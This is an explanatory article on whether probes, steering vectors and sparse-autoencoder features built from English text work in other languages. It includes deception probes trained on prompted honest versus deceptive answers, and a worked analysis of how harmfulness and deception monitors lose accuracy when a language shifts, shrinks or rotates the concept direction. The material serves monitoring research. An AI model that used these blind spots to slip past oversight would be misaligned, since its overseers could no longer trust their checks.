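# How well English-derived probes, steering vectors and dictionary features work in other languages

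## Reading and steering a model with directions learned from English

Researchers use linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to examine a language model's internal computations for properties that its written answers may not reveal, such as deception, and sometimes to alter those computations to change its behaviour. They build most of these tools from English text, but people use the models in many languages. Cross-lingual transfer is how well a tool built from one language works on another without refitting.

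Probes, steering vectors and dictionary features all rely on the assumption that a concept such as truth or harmfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers a model computes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the smallest of the Llama 2 models from Meta, which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers. These vectors pass through 32 layers. At each layer the model computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to what was already there:

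hᵢ(j) = hᵢ(j − 1) + fⱼ(h₁(j − 1), …, hᵢ(j − 1))

Here i is the token's position, j is the layer and fⱼ is the layer's computation. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value h at one token and one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, something written at an early layer can still be there many layers later. A vector added by a researcher enters the later computation in the same way as a layer's own update.

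### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on an activation. Its score is

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and b is a constant. A score above some threshold counts as a positive. To make a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without a property, runs them through the model, records h at a chosen layer, and finds a w and b that separate the two groups. The model itself does not change. Since a text has many tokens, the researcher also has to choose between the last token's activation and some kind of average.

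There are two usual ways to get w. Logistic regression passes the score through σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. The other method subtracts the mean activation of the negative texts from that of the positive texts, so w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and needs no optimisation. This does not determine b; *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) then fits it by logistic regression with w fixed.

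The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature then affects any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this effect, which improves classification but moves w off the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction, provided the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark also give a tilted version of the difference-of-means probe, but they recommend it only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not the case when the language changes.

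A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information but, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out, not that the model uses it when it generates text.

### Steering vectors

Steering is one way to test for use. A researcher picks a direction v and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The vector v usually comes from contrast pairs, which are matched texts that differ in one property. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built their pairs for deception from 306 facts. In each pair, one system prompt describes an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. The assistant then begins to state the same fact in both texts, with the last five words cut off so that the sentence could still end truthfully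 or not. They recorded activations only on the words of the fact. Those words are identical in both texts, so subtracting one mean from the other cancels their content and leaves the effect of the system prompt. They scaled each vector so that α = 1 moves the average "honest" activation onto the average "deceptive" one, and tried values of α from −2 to 2.

The same direction can serve as both w and v, but one that works well as one may not work well as the other. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression was better for detection and difference of means was better for steering when the concept was deception or high-stakes situations. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the pattern reversed. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. So evidence that an English probe transfers to Thai doesn't show that an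 English steering vector will too.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, someone decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, write the two halves as

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

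The encoder (the first line) turns an activation into a much longer list f of feature strengths, with σ setting every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, each of which is one feature's direction. In its basic form, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries, which makes f sparse. The *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. A researcher can read a feature's strength like a probe score, or add its column to the stream as a steering vector.

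This training doesn't label the features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the labeling in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and, for each feature, showed a second language model 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked. That model wrote a brief description, the feature label. To score the label, they gave it to a language model and checked how well the model could pick out the excerpts on which the feature was active. Labels written only from the strongest activations were specific and accurate for those cases but did not cover the rest of what activated the feature. Because a label summarizes a feature's activations in one sample of text, a good score on more text from the same corpus doesn't show that the label holds in languages that the corpus barely contains.

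### Measures

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of examples that a preset cut-off classifies correctly. If every score in some language dropped by the same amount, AUROC within that language would stay the same, but accuracy could fall sharply. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC because they have no threshold that is comparable across methods or datasets. That is reasonable for comparing probes, but a monitor that raises alarms needs a threshold.

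Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, calculated as u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers use it to compare directions found in different languages, and to compare the activations of a sentence and its translation. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can you map it to English?* that a model's activations lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences look similar. They therefore count how often a text is closer to its own translation than to other texts, instead of using the raw similarity.

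Studies often group languages into resource tiers by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A language is commonly called high-resource if it has more than 1% of pages, medium-resource if it has between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it has less. These tiers reflect a language's share of the web, which can differ from its share of a model's training data. German is high-resource by this count but made up 0.17% of the Llama 2 corpus, which was 89.7% English, according to Wendler and colleagues.

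### Why English directions might work elsewhere

Researchers expect these directions to transfer across languages because there is evidence that a model's middle layers represent meaning in a way that languages partly share. In an early and much-cited 2024 experiment, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts with one obvious next word, such as the Chinese translation of a French word. They then used the logit lens to find which word was most probable at each layer. This technique takes the model's final step, which converts activations into word probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out up to about layer 40. The English version of the correct word was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to 70, and this reversed only in the last ten layers.

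This could mean that the model translates into English and back. Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the middle layers hold concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The logit lens alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it picks up only the part of an activation that is relevant to predicting the next word, and that part was small in the middle layers.

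Later work intervened on the activations. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a probe and listed the 32 features that influenced it most. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to half, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When they removed every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages, probe performance on Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. This is among the most favourable evidence for transfer, but it concerns grammar, and a grammatical category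 like plural is much better defined than deception.

Ravisankar and colleagues took 148 reading-comprehension questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian, and copied an activation from the English run into the Italian one. Doing this at layer 14 of 32, on the second-to-last token, corrected 68.9% of the answers. Some of the effect could come from copying the answer letter rather than the meaning, so they repeated the procedure with unrelated English questions that had the same answer letter. Activations from the English version of the same question corrected 41.2 percentage points more answers than activations from the unrelated questions. An English activation can evidently replace an Italian one in the middle of the network, but the match is imperfect, since in these cases the model had not built an equivalent activation from the Italian text. For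 all the languages they examined, activations were most similar to the English ones in the middle layers, and the similarity was higher for Spanish and German than for Hindi and Thai.

Models seem to develop representations shared across languages even without translated text in their training data. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares Finnish-English models trained with different amounts of translated text, and all of them share representations between the two languages in the same middle layers.

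Those layers still carry information about which language the text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained classifiers to recognise some 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. The average F1 score, a measure of classification quality where 1 means no errors, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Sentences with the same content in Spanish, Portuguese and French also clustered by language at every layer, each language around its own mean. The difference between a language's mean activation and the English mean at the same layer is its language offset. These results come from one small model, and Martins and Dunn acknowledge that they are compatible with shared concepts. A vector with thousands of entries can represent language along some directions and meaning along others.

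In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English wording of the answers was more probable than the wording in the prompt's own language. The reverse was true in Gemma 2 27B and the two larger Qwen models. If that holds generally, results from small models may overstate how much larger ones share across languages, which would be discouraging for English-based tools. However, the logit lens has the same limitation here as it did for Llama 2.

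### Why the tools come from English, and how to test them

Starting in English is practical because the data is already available. Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements are in English, as are Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on The Pile, a mostly English corpus, even for a model designed to be multilingual. For their dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues instead used the same mix of text as Gemma 3's pretraining. English may also be the best source language when only one is available. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.2 1B, probes for grammatical correctness transferred better when trained on English than on other languages.

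*Shared Doubt* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether models work through a dominant language or a neutral space, but they can test whether a given probe works in Turkish without settling this. They can train the probe on English, freeze w, b and the threshold, apply it to labelled Turkish examples, and compare the result with that of a native probe, one trained on Turkish. The comparison helps explain a low score. If the native probe does well and the English one does not, the information is present but the English direction doesn't capture it. If both do badly, the model may not represent the property linearly in Turkish, or the test data may be poor.

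A probe also has to work in the language it was trained on before it can transfer to another. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports probes for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages. In four of them, the probe did no better than chance when tested in the same language it was trained on.

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) compared English probes with native probes, which are trained in the target language, in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*. The probes predict how likely a model is to solve a mathematics problem before it writes anything. They translated 3,000 English problems into nine languages and applied the English probe unchanged. For Qwen3 4B, its average AUROC was 0.729, against 0.758 for the native probes. Across all eight model configurations, the gap was wider, at 4.9 points. The predicted probabilities transferred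 less well than the ranking. For Qwen3 4B, the English probe's probabilities differed from the observed success rates by 0.125 on average, compared with 0.031 for the native probes. Some of that error probably comes from the model's uneven ability across languages, since it solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili.

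## How an English-derived direction can fail in another language

Paganelli and colleagues found that an English probe's ranking can transfer better than its predicted probabilities. This can happen because an English direction can fail in several ways, each of which affects only some measurements. A simple model of an activation shows which measurements each failure affects.

### An activation as a sum of parts

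Take harmfulness as the property, and let y be +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one. At a given layer, a text in language ℓ has the activation

h = m + o_ℓ + y·d_ℓ + ε

Here m is the part shared across languages, set to the English mean, so the language offset o_ℓ is zero for English. Each language's mean gives harmful and harmless texts equal weight. The concept part d_ℓ is the vector from the midpoint between the two class means to the harmful mean, and it may differ by language. The noise ε covers everything else about the text, such as its topic, and averages zero within each class.

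This equation can fit any activations, because each language has its own offset and its own concept part, so the important question is how much the concept part varies between languages. We can write that part as d_ℓ = c + r_ℓ, where c is common to all languages and r_ℓ is specific to language ℓ. Statisticians call r_ℓ an interaction, because it makes the effect of harmfulness on the activation depend on the language.

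*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) proposed that a sentence's representation in multilingual BERT is the sum of a language-specific component and a language-neutral one, and estimated the language-specific component by averaging over sentences. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they computed the mean activation and the directions in which activations varied most, which together define the language's subspace. They then projected one language's activations onto another language's subspace and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The predictions became much worse, but in the middle layers they became only moderately worse if the second language's subspace was first moved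 to the first language's mean. In layers 6 to 11, the remaining mismatch was equivalent on average to a rotation of less than five degrees, or a rescaling of less than 1.6 times. Adding the difference between two languages' means to the activations made the model predict more words from the second language.

These results suggest that languages differ mainly by an offset, which would make English-derived tools more likely to work in other languages. But the five degrees describe whole subspaces with hundreds of dimensions, and a single concept direction could rotate much further without noticeably changing that figure. Chang and colleagues caution that similar distributions along a direction do not prove that it encodes the same feature in both languages. Of their 88 languages, 52 were Indo-European, which probably makes languages look more alike than they are.

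Later work has studied the parts separately. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined eight European languages in three models that generate text. After an adjustment for correlations in the data, the directions that distinguish one language from another were mostly close to perpendicular, but those for related languages overlapped more. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) estimated the size of the interaction, using 101 basic words in 135 languages and the encoder of Meta's NLLB-200 translation model. Word meaning accounted for 44.7% of the variance, language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. When the words were placed inside an English sentence, the language share fell to 3.8%, while the remainder barely changed, at 31.8%. With only one vector per word and language, the interaction can't be separated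 from noise and translation errors, so the remainder is an upper limit on the interaction, but one high enough to allow a substantial r_ℓ.

### Four failures in numbers

Suppose an English probe has weights w, with b set so that the English mean scores zero. Its score for a text in language ℓ is then

s = w·o_ℓ + y(w·d_ℓ) + w·ε

The offset moves both classes together, the concept part sets the distance D = 2w·d_ℓ between their means, and the noise spreads each class out. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean D and standard deviation √2σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

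AUROC = Φ(D / √2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, build on this textbook formula to predict how well probes transfer between datasets.

In an invented example, harmful English texts score +2 on average and harmless ones −2. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags any text that scores above 0. The AUROC is Φ(2.83), or 0.998. The probe detects 97.7% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones.

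If we apply the probe to Thai and the Thai offset lowers every score by 1.5, harmful texts average +0.5 and harmless ones −3.5. The distance between the averages is still 4, so AUROC is still 0.998, but detection at the English threshold drops to 69%. Moving the threshold to −1.5 fully restores the English detection rate. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) observed shifts of this kind in harmfulness scores.

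If there is instead no offset but the Thai concept part is half as long, the means become +1 and −1, and AUROC falls to 0.92. Detection is 84% and the false alarm rate is 16%, and no threshold restores both to their English values. Training a native probe doesn't help either. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove that no classifier can exceed the AUROC of the best linear probe when both classes are normally distributed with the same noise.

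The loss depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. If all Thai activations moved halfway towards their mean, signal and noise would both halve and AUROC would stay at 0.998. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that activations in lower-resource languages lie closer together in angle, and takes this as a sign of poorer separability. Separability may be poorer, but the smaller angles alone do not show that the concept signal shrinks more than the noise.

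A rotation can produce the same scores as a shrunken signal. If the Thai concept part keeps its full length but points 60 degrees away from the English one, w·d_ℓ is multiplied by cos 60° = 0.5, and the English probe again has an AUROC of 0.92 and a detection rate of 84%. Unlike with a shrunken signal, a native probe can point along the Thai direction and recover the full AUROC of 0.998.

The 60-degree calculation assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of real activations. A small rotation toward noisy directions may weaken the probe more than a large rotation that avoids them. The accurate measure is a cosine that weights each direction by its noise. In the analysis by Ying and colleagues, this weighted cosine equals the fraction of the best native probe's signal-to-noise ratio that the transferred probe keeps. Their experiments, which compared datasets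 rather than languages, used a cosine with a closely related weighting. It explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in every condition, whereas the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

In the remaining case, the probe never learned the concept properly. For example, the harmful English examples might be mostly short commands and the harmless ones mostly longer questions. If this surface cue accounted for half of the separation, the probe would reach 0.998 on any test set that preserved the cue, including a Thai translation, and transfer would look perfect. Without the cue, it would reach 0.92 in both Thai and English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports near-perfect transfer to low-resource languages that broke down when the harmless examples resembled harmful ones. A cue can also depend on English words and disappear in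 translation. A native probe might then still do well by using cues in its own Thai training data, which would look like a rotation.

AUROC is also insensitive to changes in separation near its maximum. Hai and Li measured separations of roughly 8 to 40 standard deviations between texts with explicit demographic markers. The 60-degree rotation would reduce a separation of 8 to 4, but AUROC would fall only from almost exactly 1 to 0.998. An English-derived direction can therefore lose half its signal in another language and still score almost perfectly on an easy test.

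### What an offset can and cannot change

Within one language, a constant offset has no effect on a linear probe's AUROC, however large it is. Adding a vector o to every Thai activation changes a text's score from s = w·h + b to

w·(h + o) + b = s + w·o

The added term w·o is the same number for every Thai text. If a harmful text has score s⁺ and a harmless text has score s⁻, then s⁺ + w·o is greater than s⁻ + w·o exactly when s⁺ is greater than s⁻. Ties also remain ties, so AUROC stays the same, whether or not the scores are normally distributed. For the same reason, subtracting a language's mean cannot improve the AUROC of a fixed linear probe within that language, although it can correct the probe's threshold.

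The proof requires a linear score and an offset that is constant at the layer where the probe reads. An offset at an earlier layer passes through non-linear computations, which may turn it into a change in the concept part. SAE features are also non-linear, because the encoder sets weak values to zero. If the example probe were an SAE feature with its cut-off at 0, the shift of −1.5 would give 31% of harmful Thai texts a score of zero, the same as most harmless ones, and AUROC would fall from about 0.99 to 0.85.

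The shift does lower accuracy at a fixed threshold, from 97.7% to 84.6% with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Halving the signal instead lowers it to 84.1%, so it is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a new threshold would fix the problem.

Studies of other kinds of transfer have found both threshold failures and ranking failures. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a probe for compliance between 20 subject domains, and its average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave 26% or more in the worst 5% of cases. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), ranking failed when probes were transferred between two safety benchmarks for models that process images and text. On one model, transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.67, while probes trained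 on the target benchmark reached 0.80 to 0.98. Setting a new threshold controlled false alarms but did not restore detection.

An offset also changes AUROC when a researcher pools several languages, because the calculation then compares harmful texts in one language with harmless texts in another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in clinical machine learning, expresses the pooled value as a weighted average of the comparisons within and between groups. With equal numbers of English and Thai texts and a shift of −1.5, AUROC is 0.998 within each language. Harmful Thai texts outscore harmless English ones 96.1% of the time, and harmful English texts almost always outscore harmless Thai ones, so the pooled AUROC is 0.989. With a shift of −4, it would fall to 0.87, even though the probe still ranked texts within each language as well as before. If most of the harmful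 texts were English and most of the harmless ones Thai, the offset would help to separate them, and the pooled AUROC could overstate how well the probe detects harm.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in toxicity classifiers that gave higher scores to comments mentioning certain identities. It recommends reporting the between-group comparisons separately, and also comparing positives from one group with positives from the other. Comparing positives can detect shifts too small to rank any negative above a positive. In the Thai example, a harmful English text scores higher than a harmful Thai one 86% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no shift.

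### What subtracting English class means removes

In terms of the model, the difference of means behind many English probes and steering vectors is

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (m + d_en) − (m − d_en) = 2d_en = 2(c + r_en)

Everything the English texts have in common, including anything that marks them as English, is part of m, so the subtraction cancels it. The interaction r_en remains because it has opposite signs in the two classes. Mathewson makes the equivalent point about differences between words in the same language. Collecting more English examples averages out the noise but does not remove r_en. The subtraction also does not remove the Thai offset, which affects the probe's scores on Thai text unless w is perpendicular to it.

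If c, r_en and the Thai interaction r_th are perpendicular to one another and equally long, the cosine between the English and Thai concept parts is |c|² / (√2|c| · √2|c|) = 0.5. The 60-degree rotation is therefore expected if the language-specific part is as large as the shared part. An English-derived steering vector would then move a Thai activation only half as far along the Thai direction as along the English one, and the rest of the movement would be perpendicular to the Thai direction.

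### Telling the failures apart

Real languages can show several of these failures at once. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted a direction for the helpful-assistant persona in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 to 0.911, compared with 0.969 between two independent English extractions. In languages with less web text, the direction was also shorter and the model's default state lay further from the assistant end of the English axis. The lower cosines suggest rotation, the shorter directions suggest a smaller signal, and the different default state suggests a shift, although the earlier doubt about noise also applies to the shorter directions.

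A direction estimated from few examples is noisy, and that noise can look like rotation between languages. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) checks for this in English, Hausa and Yoruba by repeatedly splitting the topics in half and comparing the sentiment directions from the two halves. If the directions from two Yoruba halves had a cosine of 0.6, for example, each would have a cosine of about 0.77 with the true Yoruba direction. A cosine of 0.77 between one of those directions and a precise English direction would then be no evidence of rotation.

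The table uses the numbers from the worked example.

| Failure | English probe's AUROC in Thai | Detection at the English threshold | Native probe's AUROC | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shift by −1.5 | 0.998 | 69% | 0.998 | Mean scores by class; detection recovers with a new threshold |
| Concept signal halves | 0.92 | 84% | 0.92 | Native probe does no better than the English one |
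| Concept direction rotates by 60° | 0.92 | 84% | 0.998 | Native probe does better; directions differ by more than sampling error |
| Surface cue supplied half the separation | 0.998 with the cue, 0.92 without | 97.7% with the cue, 84% without | Depends on cues in its own training data | Harmless texts worded like harmful ones, in English as well as Thai |

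## English-trained probes for truth, grammar and deception, tested layer by layer

Researchers have tested English-trained probes and directions on false answers, ungrammatical sentences, negation and instructed lying in other languages, often alongside ones trained in those languages. The English-trained ones score anywhere from worse than guessing to perfect. Some of that variation reflects real differences between concepts and models, but some comes from how easy the test was and which layer the researchers read.

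### False answers

In this literature, a hallucination is a factually wrong answer, and a hallucination detector predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is wrong. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested detectors in English and Arabic on six models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the questions into Arabic, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand and kept 772 of the 817. Each model answered in both languages, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

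The detector is a small neural network, not a linear probe on a single activation. Its inputs measure how much the activations and attention patterns change from one layer to the next and how confident the model was in each token. Alansari and colleagues rescaled every input separately in each language, because token probabilities are lower and more spread out in Arabic. This removes any constant shift between the languages, so the scores below show how well the detector transfers after a correction that needs Arabic data but not Arabic labels.

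| Model | Arabic test, Arabic training | Arabic test, English training | English test, English training | English test, Arabic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |

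On Arabic, the English detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.626, against 0.745 for the native ones. The gap varied widely between models. Phi-4-mini showed no loss, and Aya and Qwen2.5 lost less than four points, which could be chance with only 193 test questions. The English detectors did no better than guessing on ALLaM and worse than guessing on SILMA. Both models have a particular focus on Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suggest that this leaves their English and Arabic representations less aligned. Two models are weak evidence for that, and Ministral, which has no such focus, lost 16 points.

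SILMA's score of 0.433 means that the English detector tended to rank correct Arabic answers as more suspicious than false ones. For a linear probe, this would correspond to a rotation of more than 90 degrees. The reversal came from the inputs that track changes in activations. A detector trained only on these scored 0.324, while one trained on attention and token probabilities scored 0.753, close to the 0.793 of its Arabic-trained equivalent. SILMA therefore has a signal that English and Arabic share, but the full detector relied too heavily on the activation changes, which did not transfer.

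The gap was smaller on HalluScore, a set of questions written in Arabic rather than translated, where the English detectors averaged 0.65 and the native ones 0.68. The gap shrank mostly because the native detectors did worse there, so it is weak evidence that transfer improves on original Arabic text.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions asked for facts such as the capital of a county, or came from multiple-choice exams in science and the humanities. The detector was again a small neural network, but it read the final layer directly, at the first token of the answer. The models answered far fewer questions correctly in lower-resource languages, and their accuracy often fell several times as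 much as that of detectors trained in the same language. Detectors trained only on English performed poorly in the other languages, but adding training examples from the target language reduced the gap.

The English detectors therefore missed information that the native ones could find. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Datta and colleagues marked a factual answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, which was less reliable outside English, but they used the same labels for both kinds of detector. A language offset is harder to rule out because this detector is not linear, so an offset can change its AUROC.

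### Grammatical sentences

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a logistic-regression grammar probe trained on 50,000 English sentences from newspapers and books, and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe used the layer that worked best on held-out English sentences of the same kind, such as layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. It then scored sentences from published benchmarks in six other languages. For each language, the last column of the table gives the best result from a probe trained on one of the other five.

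| Test language | Gemma 2 9B, English probe | Llama 3.2 1B, English probe | Llama 3.2 1B, best non-English probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The choice of benchmark evidently affects the scores a lot. The Gemma 2 9B probe scored about 0.80 on two English benchmarks and 0.69 on a third, which is below its Swedish score. Without native probes, we can't tell how much of each score reflects the language, so these results don't establish that transfer weakens with distance from English. The English probe still has some practical value. In all six languages, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than Gemma 2 9B's sentence probabilities did, although the probabilities were better at picking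 the grammatical sentence from a closely matched Dutch pair.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, provide the missing comparison with native probes, meaning probes trained in the target language. They used difference-of-means probes, usually fitted to 1,600 sentences, and read only the final layer. They tested English probes from five models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. English probes succeeded nearly as often as native ones in the two Llama models, but much less often in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B. This criterion is easy to meet, since even the successful native probes outside English averaged only 61.4% accuracy.

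Li and Kim link the good Llama results to multilingual training, but Qwen3 4B does not fit this explanation well. Paganelli and colleagues trained probes on English to predict success on mathematics problems, and in the same Qwen model these probes lost little AUROC in other languages. The concept being probed and the layer probably matter as much as the model's training.

### English as the source language

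In Llama 3.2 1B, no probe trained on another language beat the English one on any of the six benchmarks. Most of the others scored close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* attributes this to the dominance of English in the model's training data. However, the English probe was trained on a large, varied set of corrupted sentences, while the others were trained on benchmarks that differ in size and in the errors they contain. A fairer test would train probes on Swedish or Japanese newspaper text corrupted in the same way.

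English had no general advantage over Arabic as a source language. Relative to the native detectors, English transferred better in Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Aya, and Arabic transferred better in the other three models. The imbalance was largest in Aya, where the English detector lost under three points on Arabic but the Arabic detector lost 26 points on English. If the two languages represented the property in the same way, transfer should work about equally well in both directions, so good transfer from English isn't enough to show that they do.

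### Negation

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested a direction by steering with it instead of using it as a probe. They wrote 150 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The two sentences in each pair were identical except that one was negated. For each language, they computed a negation direction as the difference between the mean activations for the negated and non-negated sentences. They then asked a model to translate a new sentence and added or subtracted the direction on that sentence's tokens. They counted an attempt as successful if the translation gained or lost its negation, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its meaning.

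With the layer chosen using English alone, the English direction succeeded at least 88% of the time on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B. It sometimes beat the target language's own direction. For adding negation to Vietnamese sentences in Gemma 3 4B, the English direction succeeded at least 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the Vietnamese direction. Each direction's strength was tuned on its own language, so the English direction may have done better only because it was applied more strongly. It was less reliable in other models, where its success rate for adding negation fell as low as 48%.

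The strongest evidence comes from Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose the direction, layer or strength. The English direction succeeded at least 93% of the time in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, and at least 85% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. A single SAE feature selected on English worked almost as well in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, the selected feature removed negation from only 57% of the original Vietnamese test sentences and was also active less often in Vietnamese.

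The directions were only moderately similar, with cosines between languages of 0.48 to 0.82. At 0.48, an English vector moves activations about half as far along the other language's direction as that language's own vector of equal length would. Doubling the steering strength can make up for this, provided the movement in other directions does no harm. Doubling a probe's weights does not help, because it also doubles the noise in the probe's scores.

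These results are more about how a model reads a negated sentence than how it writes one, because the instruction to translate was always in English, and so was the output unless the source was English. The direction seems to capture more than the word "not". Subtracting it reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 cases where a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling".

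### Instructed lies

The highest scores come from a test of deception. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, asked Qwen2.5 1.5B about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, using plain questions to elicit honest answers and a fictional game in which a false answer was true to elicit lies. Nyoma trained the probe on the cosine similarities between the model's activations and those from 48 neutral English prompts, rather than on the raw activations. The activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the model. A probe trained on the English examples had an AUROC of 1.000 in each of the other four languages.

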